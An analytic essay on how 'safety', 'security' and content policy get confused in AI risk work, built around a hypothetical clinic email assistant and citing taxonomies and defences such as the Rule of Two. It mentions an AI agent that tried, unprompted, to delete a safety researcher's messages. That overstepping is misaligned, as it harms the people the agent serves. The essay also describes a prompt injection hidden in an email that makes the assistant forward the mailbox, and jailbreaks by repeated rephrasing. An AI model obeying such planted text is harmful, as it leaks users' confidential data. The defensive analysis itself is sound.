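# How AI risk practice confuses safety, security and content policy

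## Four kinds of failure and the disputed words for them

AI safety and AI security are overlapping fields that deal with the harm artificial intelligence can do. Both took their names from older branches of engineering. Safety engineers try to keep aircraft, reactors and medical devices from hurting people. Security engineers protect computers and data from people who want to steal, alter or disable them. A third field, content policy, came from online platforms, which write rules about what users may post. Companies that build chatbots and AI assistants do all three on one product, and their vocabularies have become mixed. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, complain that researchers and policy makers often use "safety" and "security" interchangeably, although the problems they describe require different tools and expertise.

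### An assistant in a clinic's inbox

A medical clinic might use an AI assistant to handle its email. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The company that trained the model and operates it is the provider, and the clinic's staff are the users. The assistant also has tools for searching the mailbox and for sending or forwarding messages. In the July 2026 working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla explains that the model produces specially structured text that names a tool, and ordinary software around the model reads that text and runs the tool. A mistaken sentence and a mistaken action therefore both begin as text from the model, and they differ in whether that text goes to somebody's screen or to a program that sends mail.

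Suppose that four reports about the assistant reach the provider in one week.

The model refused at first, but a member of staff kept rephrasing his request until it wrote a racial slur. The slur is a content-policy violation, an output that breaks the provider's rules on acceptable content. His final wording was a jailbreak, which is user input that gets a model to produce what its provider trained it to refuse.

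A receptionist asks an AI assistant to summarize the morning's messages. One of them, from a stranger, contains a line in invisible type telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address, and the assistant does so. The line is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material a model reads, which the model follows as if it came from its user or developer. According to Rescorla, models have this weakness because they receive the user's instructions and the material to process as a single stream, and the markers between the two do not reliably prevent confusion. The outcome is an adversarial compromise, in which an attacker makes a system act against its user or operator.

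Another user has obtained help growing a dangerous pathogen. This is catastrophic misuse, in which a user gets a system's help to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. People in the field classify the weapons cases as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

Finally, the assistant has answered a patient's question about opening hours and, without being asked, added a dose for the patient's medicine that is ten times too high. This is an accidental failure, meaning harm from the system's own behaviour when nobody is attacking or misusing it.

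| Report | Who acts | Who suffers | What needs protection | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slur | The user | Perhaps nobody; otherwise whoever reads it, and the provider's reputation | The provider's content rule | More training, an output filter, a different rule, or nothing |
| The forwarded mailbox | The stranger who sent the email | The clinic and its patients | Confidentiality of the mail | Limits on what the assistant may send, and to whom |
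| The pathogen | The user | The public | Human life on a large scale | Refusals and filters, checks on users, control of physical materials |
| The wrong dose | Nobody hostile | The patient | The patient's health | Tests of medical accuracy, a bar on stating doses, review by a clinician |

Information security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that data stays away from people with no right to it, integrity means that nobody alters data or a system's workings without authority, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. The wrong dose fits this scheme badly because the mail is still private, nobody has tampered with the assistant, and it is running normally. The user's position also changes from report to report. The receptionist is a victim, while the provider must resist the person who wants the pathogen. The remedies also do not transfer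 from one failure to another. Blocking mail to outside addresses would have protected the mailbox but done nothing about the slur or the pathogen.

### Content rules

The slur differs from the other failures because it breaks a content policy, a rule that a company makes for its own product, and breaking such a rule need not hurt anyone. Rescorla notes that many mainstream platforms have much stricter content rules than the law requires, such as the restrictions on pornographic apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. Some Chinese models' refusal to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre is a more awkward case. A user who gets an accurate account from such a model has bypassed the provider's rule, but the only effect is that the user learns about the massacre.

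A breach does not require an attack either. In a discussion of failures that neither users nor developers want, Rescorla recounts how an attempt to make the chatbot Grok less "woke" ended with Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Harm can also occur without breaking a content rule. A clinic's assistant that gives the wrong dose probably breaks none, since it is allowed to discuss medicines.

A broad rulebook can put very different outputs under one word. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model's responses violate a written assessment standard across eleven categories, including hate, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, intellectual property and sexual content. The slur and the pathogen instructions would both count as violations. The benchmark also gives results by category, but a reader who sees only the overall rate can't tell the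 two apart.

### Intent, direction and input

Well before chatbots, engineers disagreed about what "safety" and "security" mean. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared definitions from the power grid, nuclear power generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) compares the definitions in two international standards. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security as the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Even these definitions can overlap, since a theft of medical records could easily be a failure of both safety and information security. Writers on AI have tried to separate the terms more cleanly, but they draw the line in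 different places.

Lin, Sun and Shroff distinguish AI safety from AI security by whether the harm is intended. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments or institutions, even when inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, so that confidentiality, integrity and availability are preserved. In their account, a security problem has an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to exploit or damage it, and a vulnerability that lets the adversary do so.

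They explain why intent matters with an example from data transmission. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, a short value *S* = CRC(*m*) that anyone can compute from the message using a public formula. Bob computes the checksum of the message he receives, *m′*, and if CRC(*m′*) differs from *S*, he knows that noise has damaged something. The checksum does not protect against an interceptor, Eve, who can adapt to the defence in a way that noise cannot. She can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. To guard against her, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that she shares only with Bob.

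This test easily sorts two of the clinic's reports. Lin and colleagues' example of a safety problem is a language model that gives wrong medical advice because of limits in its training data, and the mailbox report has the asset, adversary and vulnerability of a security problem. They also list jailbreaking and deliberate misuse under security, which covers the slur and pathogen reports. This fits their own definition only loosely, because a user who plainly asks for a pathogen protocol and receives one has not attacked data, algorithms or operations. The same summary of chatbot risks lists "avoiding generation of inherently harmful instructions" under safety. The pathogen report is therefore a security problem if classified by the user's purpose, but a safety problem if classified by the content of the answer.

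In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) instead distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety means preventing a system from affecting its environment in an undesirable or harmful way. Security means preventing agents or conditions in the environment, often adversarial ones, from affecting the system in such a way. Zhao finds the same idea in work by Bloomfield and Rushby, who describe it as the classical usage for critical systems. Zhao cautions that it is not a complete definition.

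By this test, the wrong dose and the pathogen are both safety matters, because the harm runs from the assistant to the world, whatever the user intended. The slur is a safety matter if it hurts somebody and otherwise fits neither category. The mailbox starts as a security matter, because an email from outside acts on the assistant and confidentiality is lost. But the patients whose records leak are part of the assistant's environment, so the harm then runs from the assistant to the world as well. Khlaaf's definitions allow for this overlap. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone intends it, and its risk depends on how probable and how severe the harm would be. A threat is an undesirable event that can affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it can lead to a hazard or be one.

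Rescorla sorts failures by whether the input is malicious. In a safety issue, no party is malicious and everyone uses the system more or less as intended, while a security issue involves at least one malicious party. The draft includes a case almost identical to the clinic's mailbox case, in which an email makes an agent leak the user's mail when the agent summarises it, and classes it as a security issue. It also lists information that would enable chemical, nuclear or biological terrorism among the outputs that a malicious user may try to extract. By these definitions, the wrong dose is a safety issue, and the slur is a security issue if the user set out to get around the provider's controls.

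| Report | By intent (Lin and colleagues) | By direction of harm (Khlaaf) | By malicious input (Rescorla) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slur | Security | Safety if it hurts someone, otherwise neither | Security, if the user meant to evade the rule |
| The forwarded mailbox | Security | Security first, then harm to patients | Security |
| The pathogen | Security by purpose, safety by content | Safety | Security |
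| The wrong dose | Safety | Safety | Safety |

The classification in the bottom row depends on the story's stipulation that nobody was hostile. Rescorla's malicious party may be the provider itself, or somebody who planted false material in the training data. If either caused the wrong dose, it would be a security issue, although the patient would receive the same email. Lin and colleagues likewise class an X-ray misread because of image artefacts as a safety problem, and a diagnosis skewed by poisoned training data as a security problem. The person who opens the report about the dose cannot know whether the cause was malicious. Khlaaf's test has an advantage at that point because the direction of the harm to the patient is clear before anyone has found the cause.

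### Jailbreaks on both sides of the line

The definitions differ most on jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues and Rescorla treat them as security problems, as does Stamos (2026) in *AI Safety Part I*, a Stanford University course lecture. Under Khlaaf's test, the harmful answer is a safety matter, but Khlaaf also describes a model's readiness to combat adversarial inputs as security. A single conversation is therefore both a safety and a security matter, because the user manipulates the model and the resulting harm occurs outside it.

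Jailbreaking can reasonably be called a security problem because the user adapts. Rescorla describes an arms race in which attackers keep finding ways past new defences, some as simple as recasting a forbidden request in verse. A provider that tests its model only with straightforward questions will miss these attacks. But the security label fits poorly in other ways. In ordinary data theft, the attacker works against the system's owner or user. The employee who extracts a slur is the user. He gets around the provider's rule on an account he is entitled to use and receives what he asked for, so any victim is a third person. The severity also depends almost entirely on the output. The same way of rephrasing a request might yield a slur one day and a culture protocol the next, so no single severity rating would suit the technique.

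A test based on malice also requires facts that a provider rarely has. Rescorla calls the division by malicious input "conventional (but not universal)" and concedes that it blurs when users do not know what limits the designers meant to impose. Models sometimes refuse innocuous requests, which gives people a reason to try to get around the refusal. A nurse who asks for the maximum dose of a sedative, is refused, and writes "I will get fired if you don't help" is using a jailbreaker's method for an honest purpose, but the provider cannot tell from those words alone whether the user is a nurse or a poisoner.

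Maple and colleagues avoid this difficulty by classifying each test separately by hazard, meaning the harmful outcome, and by attack, meaning the mechanism that induces it. They define a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass safeguards and elicit outputs that the system would normally refuse. One mechanism can induce every hazard, and many mechanisms can induce the same one. In their baseline safety test, they judge the response without considering the user's intent. Under this scheme, the slur and the pathogen could have the same attack entry but different hazard entries, which seems the most accurate description available. The scheme does not cover the forwarded mailbox, because the benchmark is limited to single exchanges of text and excludes systems that use tools.

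Writers also confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. Lin and colleagues' main example of misuse under security is an attacker who uses prompt injection to make a model bypass its safety filters and produce malicious code or disinformation. If the attacker is the person typing, that is a jailbreak. The difference is whether the user wanted the result. In the clinic's reports, the employee wanted the slur, but the receptionist did not want the mailbox sent anywhere.

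### Safety as the name for everything

Some authors use "safety" for the whole field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They object both to reserving the term for catastrophes from future systems and to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, and they want people to judge efforts against harm on their merits. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) also uses "safety" broadly, for unacceptable outcomes "whether accidental or adversarial", and uses "security" for protecting the system and its assets against compromise. Qi, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish the two by the direction of the harm and by intent. In their usage,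 safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns protecting the system against malicious outsiders.

Using "safety" as an umbrella term helps people who survey or fund work against every sort of harm. It is less useful to whoever reads the reports sent to the provider, because the mailbox, pathogen and dose cases all count as safety problems but need different remedies. The slur doesn't count as a safety problem if it hurt nobody.

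Stamos also uses safety as the umbrella term and divides it by who or what causes the harm: the AI system in pursuit of the wrong goals, the system by accident, a human who uses it as a tool, or society's adoption of AI at large. This separates the dose case, an accident, from the pathogen case, which is misuse. The mailbox case fits poorly because the human who caused the harm used somebody else's tool.

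### Alignment and safety

The word "alignment" is also disputed. Stamos defines it as ensuring that AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Lin and colleagues put it first among the research areas of AI safety. Khlaaf argues instead that alignment is not part of safety. On Khlaaf's account, alignment with human values is a system requirement, which in engineering means a statement of what a system should do to satisfy its stakeholders' intent or needs. Safety work covers the harm a system could cause whether or not it meets its requirements.

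Khlaaf illustrates the difference with an automated car. One system requirement is that the car move into the correct lane for an approaching turn. From this, engineers might derive a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that always reaches the correct lane meets the system requirement but may still cause a collision on the way.

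The clinic's assistant could be unsafe in the same way. Suppose its makers want it to answer every patient promptly and politely, and it does. A patient writes that her chest hurts, and within seconds she gets a friendly reply and an appointment for Thursday. The assistant hasn't malfunctioned or broken a content rule, and nobody has attacked or misused it. To find the problem in advance, somebody has to start from the hazard, an urgent message that no human sees, and estimate how often it will occur and how much harm it could cause. The clinic might then add a safety requirement that messages about certain symptoms go straight to a nurse. "Accidental failure" has to cover this case too, even though the software did what its makers wanted.

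An alignment researcher could reply that the makers surely did not intend a patient with a heart attack to wait until Thursday, so a properly aligned assistant would have raised the alarm. Khlaaf anticipates this reply and argues that even when a specification of values aims to prevent harm, developers still need risk assessments and additional oversight, because systems that meet well-intentioned specifications produce hazards that nobody explored. This is convincing as a point about practice, since makers can write down only the harms they have thought of, but it is weaker as a point about what alignment means. One can define alignment broadly enough to include avoiding every harm people would object to, and the dispute is then about method.

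Khlaaf and West (2025) make a more political version of this argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They contend that AI developers have replaced the established terms of safety engineering with looser ones, and that the borrowed vocabulary signals compliance with safety thresholds that the systems have not met. They are concerned with military and critical infrastructure, where calling a system "safe" has long implied a definite level of acceptable risk.

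### Languages with one word

Many languages use one word for both safety and security. Spiekermann's chapter on the confusion of the two terms lists German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*. French *sécurité* also covers both meanings. Schön (2010), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, remarks that the French word often confuses even informed readers, and that some specialists add a second noun, writing *sécurité innocuité* (harmlessness) for safety and *sécurité confidentialité* for security.

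The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that this ambiguity often blurs the types of extreme risk under discussion in AI policy. For example, one Chinese standard has its own English title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, usually translated the same word as "safety" in its English version of the standard.

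Zhao proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and adopt *anbao*, a word already used in diplomacy for protective arrangements, for security. Suppose a carmaker claims to have a remedy for every hazardous scenario it has identified in an automated vehicle. An attacker who gets past the signature check on software updates could install a version that alters how the car perceives its surroundings, and the claim would no longer hold. Zhao argues that if the review documents describe both the hazards and the attack as *anquan* problems, reviewers may check only whether the hazard analysis is complete and never ask for a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they can do, what they want and what needs protection.

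## Threat modelling: who attacks, who is harmed and what is protected

Zhao worried that reviewers who look for only one kind of problem will never ask for a threat model, which security engineers normally write before they choose any defences. In an AI product, according to Rescorla, misbehaviour can come from the company that supplies the model, the sources of its training data, the customers who use the product, the documents those customers give it or the outside systems it consults. The parties involved have reason to distrust one another, and misbehaviour from any of these sources can make the whole system misbehave.

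An engineer starts a threat model by naming the assets, which are the things that need protection, and the actors who might attack them, along with each actor's goals and capabilities. The engineer then identifies the entry points, where an actor's input gets into the system, and the trust boundaries, where material from a less trusted party reaches a component with more authority. Finally, the engineer estimates the impact of a successful attack and chooses controls to prevent the attack or limit the damage.

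### A threat model for the clinic

In the forwarded mailbox case, the obvious asset is the confidentiality of the mail. A careful engineer would also list the clinic's authority to send messages in its own name as an asset, because a stranger who can make the assistant forward mail can probably also make it write to patients.

The actor is anyone who can send the clinic an email. They need no password or access to the clinic's network, and only have to guess that an assistant reads the inbox. The entry point is the body of an incoming message, but attachments and any web pages the assistant opens might work equally well. A defence that inspects only message bodies would miss attacks through those other routes.

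An AI assistant differs from older software at the trust boundary. A program that looks up a patient in a database can send the command and the patient's name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a software vendor's guide to a well-known list of AI security risks, explains that a language model has no equivalent. Even the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) arrive in the same stream as everything else the model reads. The clinic can't build a boundary inside the model between the receptionist's request and the stranger's text, but it can build one in the ordinary software that receives the model's request to send mail. That software can refuse to send to an unknown address, whatever the model has read.

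The impact depends on the assistant's permissions. If it can search every mailbox in the clinic, the stranger effectively can too.

The slur and pathogen cases share a different structure, in which the actor is the user, the entry point is the chat box, and the boundary lies between the provider's rules and the user's request. The technique may also be identical. But the assets and possible impact differ greatly, and the actor's capabilities matter in different ways. The employee who wants a slur needs only an account and some patience. Instructions for growing a pathogen harm nobody until someone follows them, so the threat model for that case has to cover what the user can do offline, including laboratory skills and access to materials.

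| Step | The slur | The forwarded mailbox | The pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | The provider's content rule and reputation | Patients' mail; the clinic's authority to send messages | The lives of the public |
| Actor | An employee with an ordinary account | A stranger who can send an email | A user with an account, laboratory skills and materials |
| Entry point | The chat box | An incoming message | The chat box |
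| Trust boundary | Provider's rules against user's request | Stranger's text against receptionist's authority | Provider's rules against user's request |
| Impact | Offence or embarrassment, often neither | Loss of confidentiality for everyone in the mailbox | Mass illness and death, if the user can do the rest |
| Controls | Refusal training, an output filter | Limits on recipients and searches, approval before sending | Refusals and filters, checks on users, control of materials |
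| Sign that the controls work | Rephrased requests rarely succeed | No mail leaves, even when the model obeys the stranger | The user gets no useful help towards the weapon |

### Three reports in one queue

Suppose instead that the provider's staff log all three reports as "the model produced a bad output". This is literally true, since even the mailbox forwarding began as text from the model, but it also leads them to look for a fix in the model's training.

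That is reasonable for the slur but a poor start for the mailbox, because the text in question was a request to send mail, which a useful assistant has to produce routinely. The entry never recorded that the forwarding instruction had come from a stranger, so an engineer trying to reproduce the fault might type it into the chat box and see the assistant carry it out. That is correct behaviour when the instruction comes from the user, and the engineer could close the report as a false alarm.

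The pathogen report could also end up with too low a severity rating. If the user got his answer by the same method the employee used to get the slur, staff may merge the two reports as duplicates. The merged report then has only one severity rating, which may have been based on the slur.

### Willison's distinction

The phrase "prompt injection" adds to the confusion because people often use it for jailbreaks. Willison, the software developer who coined it in 2022, tried to correct this in a March 2024 blog post, part of his series *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025). He defines jailbreaking as a class of attacks that try to subvert the safety filters built into models themselves, and prompt injection as a class of attacks on the applications that developers build on top of models. Prompt injection depends on concatenation, in which the developer's trusted prompt and somebody's untrusted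 text are joined into one string, and the untrusted part changes what the model does. Willison insists that an attack without this mixture is not prompt injection. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command, letting the visitor rewrite the command.

The two attacks also differ in what is at stake. Willison thought the most common risk from jailbreaking was a "screenshot attack", in which somebody tricks a model into saying something embarrassing and publishes the result. His theoretical worst case was a model that helped a user commit a crime the user could not otherwise have committed, but he knew of no real example. The harm from prompt injection depends on what the application can do. Getting a translation app to talk like a pirate is harmless, but an attacker might also get a personal assistant with access to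 email to send them confidential sales figures.

Willison's estimate of the stakes is out of date. By July 2026, Rescorla judged that existing models could mount sophisticated cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that defeats a provider's safeguards against hacking can do much more than embarrass the provider. The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection does not depend on that estimate. In a typical jailbreak, the user works against the provider's rules and gets what he asked for, whereas in the kind of prompt injection that worries Willison most, a third party supplies the text and the user is harmed.

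However, Willison's definition of prompt injection does not strictly require a third party. Many chat products join a developer's system prompt to whatever the user types, and some of their safety rules exist only in that prompt. A user who overrides such a rule is injecting and jailbreaking at once. He accepts this overlap, and adds that methods developed for jailbreaking can break defences against injection, especially defences that use AI to detect attacks. In these mixed cases, a threat model is more useful than either label because it records the victim and the asset.

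Willison also wants to keep the terms apart because some people who want models without content restrictions dismiss protection against prompt injection as censorship. But anyone who lets an assistant read their email has an interest in stopping strangers from giving it orders, whatever they think about content rules.

### Refusals and permissions

Refusal training and content filters work by recognising dangerous content. A request for a pathogen protocol looks dangerous whoever sends it, and so does the answer, so the provider can train the model to decline and can filter both its input and its output. An injected instruction can look harmless. The receptionist might well ask the assistant to forward some messages herself, so the only thing wrong with the stranger's instruction is that it came from the stranger. The model cannot reliably identify the source, and a filter that looks only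 at content will not detect the problem. Willison warns buyers that a product sold as "prompt injection" detection, but trained on known jailbreaks, may stop a disguised request for a weapon recipe and let through a plain instruction to forward mail.

Limits on data access and permissions do not depend on recognising the attack. Under Willison's "lethal trifecta" rule of thumb, a system is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Meta extended the idea in October 2025 with its Agents Rule of Two. Meta says that until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an AI agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs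 all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

The clinic's assistant has all three. Its job includes reading mail from strangers, so the clinic can't easily take that away. But the clinic could let the assistant only write drafts and have the receptionist send them. Alternatively, a separate assistant with no access to other mail could handle messages from unknown senders. OpenAI took a similar approach in 2025 with its Atlas browser, which offered a "logged out mode" that lets the agent act on websites without the user's credentials.

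The Rule of Two does not prevent every attack. Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe, although that pair can cause harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule counts access to any system that matters as sensitive, and Meta changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". More basically, Rescorla points out that restrictions on an agent's actions can stop it from leaking mail but can't stop hidden text from distorting its judgement. For example, a stranger's email might lead the assistant to describe an urgent message as routine.

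Filters can fail against both jailbreaks and prompt injection when the attacker is persistent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Willison, tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which keep adjusting to the defence. These attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Participants in a contest with 500 entrants and a $20,000 prize fund defeated every defence they faced.

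How much a filter's failures matter depends on the case. A filter that stops 99 slurs in 100 is largely successful. For application security, Willison calls 99 per cent a failing grade because a motivated attacker will look for the attack that gets through. The clinic can prepare for that by limiting what a successful injection can reach. With the pathogen, one success may also be too many, but the provider cannot contain the damage by limiting what the assistant may do, because the answer itself is the help the user wanted. Further protection has to come from checks on who has access and controls on laboratory materials.

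### How OWASP, MITRE and NIST classify the two attacks

Many companies take their threat categories from a published list instead of working out their own. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks software risks, and auditors and corporate buyers often treat its rankings as a baseline. Its current Top 10 for applications built on language models, published in August (OWASP, 2026), lists prompt injection first.

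OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the entry from the previous edition, classed jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. It still recommended different remedies for the two. Developers could use safeguards in system prompts and input handling against injection, whereas jailbreaking called for continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. The 2026 entry, as Respan summarises it, covers input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. This definition depends only on the effect on the model, regardless of who supplied the input or who is harmed, so it is wide enough to include jailbreaks.

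MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The 2025 versions of ATLAS listed LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) and LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) as separate techniques, but described a jailbreak as something an attacker achieves with a carefully crafted prompt injection. This description partly supports Pillar Security's *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, which reports that ATLAS, like the OWASP list, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, under the number AML.T0054.

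The scheme closest to a threat model is in AI 100-2, the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2025 edition sorts these attacks by the attacker's position. In a direct prompting attack, such as a jailbreak, the attacker is the system's primary user. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read, and the primary user is often the one harmed. The slur and pathogen examples would be direct attacks, and the mailbox example would be indirect. However, NIST also calls some attacks by the user "direct prompt injection", so the phrase "prompt injection" alone does not identify the attacker. Readers of OWASP's 2026 list might not find this scheme. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP maps its entries to nine frameworks, which include two other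 NIST documents but not AI 100-2.

There are good reasons to group prompt injection and jailbreaking. As Pillar Security notes, both manipulate a model's behaviour through crafted input, and a single category keeps the taxonomy simple. OWASP also writes for people who build applications, often on other companies' models. These developers see both attacks arrive as text and cannot retrain the model against either. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) recalls treating jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X showed that the two terms describe distinct problems. The security company HiddenLayer keeps the broad term and divides it, which works well as long as people use the narrower terms. In its *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, "prompt hijacking" means an attack that mixes trusted and untrusted input, while jailbreaking means an attempt to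 get past safety filters.

This confusion causes problems when somebody has to choose a defence. Pillar Security complains that product pages promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean. The leaders of the OWASP project advise readers of the 2026 edition to stop looking for a model that nobody can fool, and to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model does no serious damage. This is the right advice for the mailbox example, but in the pathogen example the fooled model's answer is what the provider needed to prevent. A provider that applied the advice to jailbreaks would neglect its main defence.

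### The wrong dose has no attacker

The clinic's fourth report, of a dose ten times too high, does not fit anywhere in the threat model because it has no actor to name. The patient who asked about opening hours was not trying to trick anyone. So an engineer who follows the steps carefully would stop at the second one.

Khlaaf argues that this is a limit of the method itself, because threat modelling protects a system from its environment and is therefore the wrong tool for finding harm that the system does to its environment. Khlaaf extends the objection to the scores that security teams use to rank vulnerabilities, such as DREAD (damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability) and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). People have proposed using scores of this kind to rank harms in AI bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report problems. Khlaaf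 replies that such scores measure the severity and likelihood of known vulnerabilities and do not assess the system's design. Khlaaf also cites critics who consider the scores subjective and lacking in academic rigour.

An assessor scoring the wrong dose under DREAD can fill in "damage" and "affected users", but can't sensibly rate "exploitability" when there is nothing to exploit. The CVSS base score depends on how an attacker would reach the flaw and on the resulting loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Even a fatal dose gets a base score of zero if the assessor finds no loss of any of the three.

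Failures like this can involve actions as well as bad answers. Rescorla mentions an AI agent that tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who works on safety and alignment, with no attacker involved. Willison describes a failure that worked the same way as a prompt injection. In June 2024, somebody built a demonstration chatbot that used the documentation for one of Willison's programs to answer questions. The documentation included a sample prompt that told a model to play a witty gerbil, and when a user asked the chatbot about the meaning of life, it replied as a gerbil. Untrusted text had changed the application's behaviour without anyone intending it.

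Security lists do include some failures of this kind. The 2026 OWASP list has an entry called Misinformation, which covers wrong or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a decision. The wrong dose fits this entry well. According to Invicti, OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a vote among practitioners and the rest on 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 were detailed enough to classify. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident data alone.

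The leaders of the OWASP project attribute the low count for prompt injection to a "defence effect", in which teams work so hard to prevent it that few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but rare or unreported attacks would produce the same low count. Mend.io (2026), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, concludes from the gap on misinformation that practitioners think mostly about attackers, while the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The claim about practitioners supports Khlaaf, but the claim about expense goes beyond the data, because a count of incidents doesn't measure their cost.

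Another OWASP entry, Excessive Agency, rose from sixth place to third. Respan says it covers excessive functions, permissions or autonomy that let a model's output cause damage, regardless of why the model misbehaved. This is very close to a hazard in Khlaaf's sense, because an assistant that can send anything to anyone is dangerous whether someone deceives it or it makes a mistake.

### A hazard analysis with a threat model inside it

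To find hazards that a category on a list does not reveal, such as the clinic's own assistant sending a patient a dangerous dose, Khlaaf proposes a hazard analysis within an operational design domain. This term from automated driving means the specific conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in city streets or in snow, so its makers have to state the conditions before they can make any claim about safety. General-purpose models usually come with no such statement. Khlaaf argues that this makes their risks intractable to assess, because there are too many possible uses, and recommends assessing each intended use separately.

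The assessors describe the domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the vector (the part of the system through which harm could arise), the protected characteristics of those people, and the assets. They then work through combinations of these and record each hazard with its source, the event that would trigger it and its likely effects. They rate each hazard's risk by combining its severity, from minor to catastrophic, with its frequency, from improbable to frequent. They choose measures to reduce the risk, turn them into safety requirements, and rate the hazard again. They repeat this until no unacceptable risk remains.

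One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data underrepresents some groups of patients. The hazard arises when the classifier is used on a patient whose skin is not white, and the likely effect is a missed cancer. Khlaaf's sample entry rates the risk "2B", meaning critical severity and probable frequency. Someone building a threat model would have no reason to include this case, because nobody attacks the classifier.

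For the clinic, the application is human health and the people include patients, the receptionist and the clinicians. Age belongs on the list of protected characteristics, since a safe dose for an adult may be dangerous for a child. With these headings in front of them, assessors would have a good chance of asking what happens when the assistant mentions a medicine. They could also record hostile and innocent triggers for the same hazard:

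| Hazard | Trigger with no attacker | Trigger with an attacker | Control that covers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient receives a dose that no clinician has checked | The assistant adds a dose to an answer about something else | A stranger's email makes the assistant write to patients | Software holds any outgoing message that mentions a dose until a clinician approves it |
| Patients' mail reaches an outsider | The assistant picks the wrong address | A hidden instruction tells the assistant to forward the mail | Software sends mail only to approved addresses |

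Here the threat model belongs in the column of hostile triggers. Khlaaf holds that when harm is the main concern, a safety framework can often include threat models, because a threat can count as a kind of hazard. Under this approach, which Khlaaf calls "security-informed safety", security engineers still do their own analysis, and its results go into the wider assessment. This helps the clinic, which can put the control on doses in place before anyone knows whether the wrong dose came from an error or an attack.

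The approach suits the clinic better than it suits the provider of a general-purpose model. Requests about the pathogen fall outside the clinic's operating domain, so the clinic has good reason to block them outright. But a person who wants a weapon will not respect a statement of intended use and can go to a general chatbot instead. The provider of that chatbot still needs a threat model that starts from the malicious user and his capabilities. The hazard analysis covers the slur only if it could hurt somebody, so a rule that protects only the provider's reputation needs a separate process.

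Frequencies are the weakest part of the method. Khlaaf leaves the estimation of likelihood to future work, and explains that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. The clinic could estimate how often the assistant gives a wrong dose by running many ordinary questions through it and counting the errors. Such a count is little help with hostile triggers, because an attacker doesn't send a random sample of emails. He keeps changing his message until one works, then reuses it. To estimate how often he would succeed, somebody has to attack the assistant the way he would.

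## Red teaming: how one name came to cover different tests

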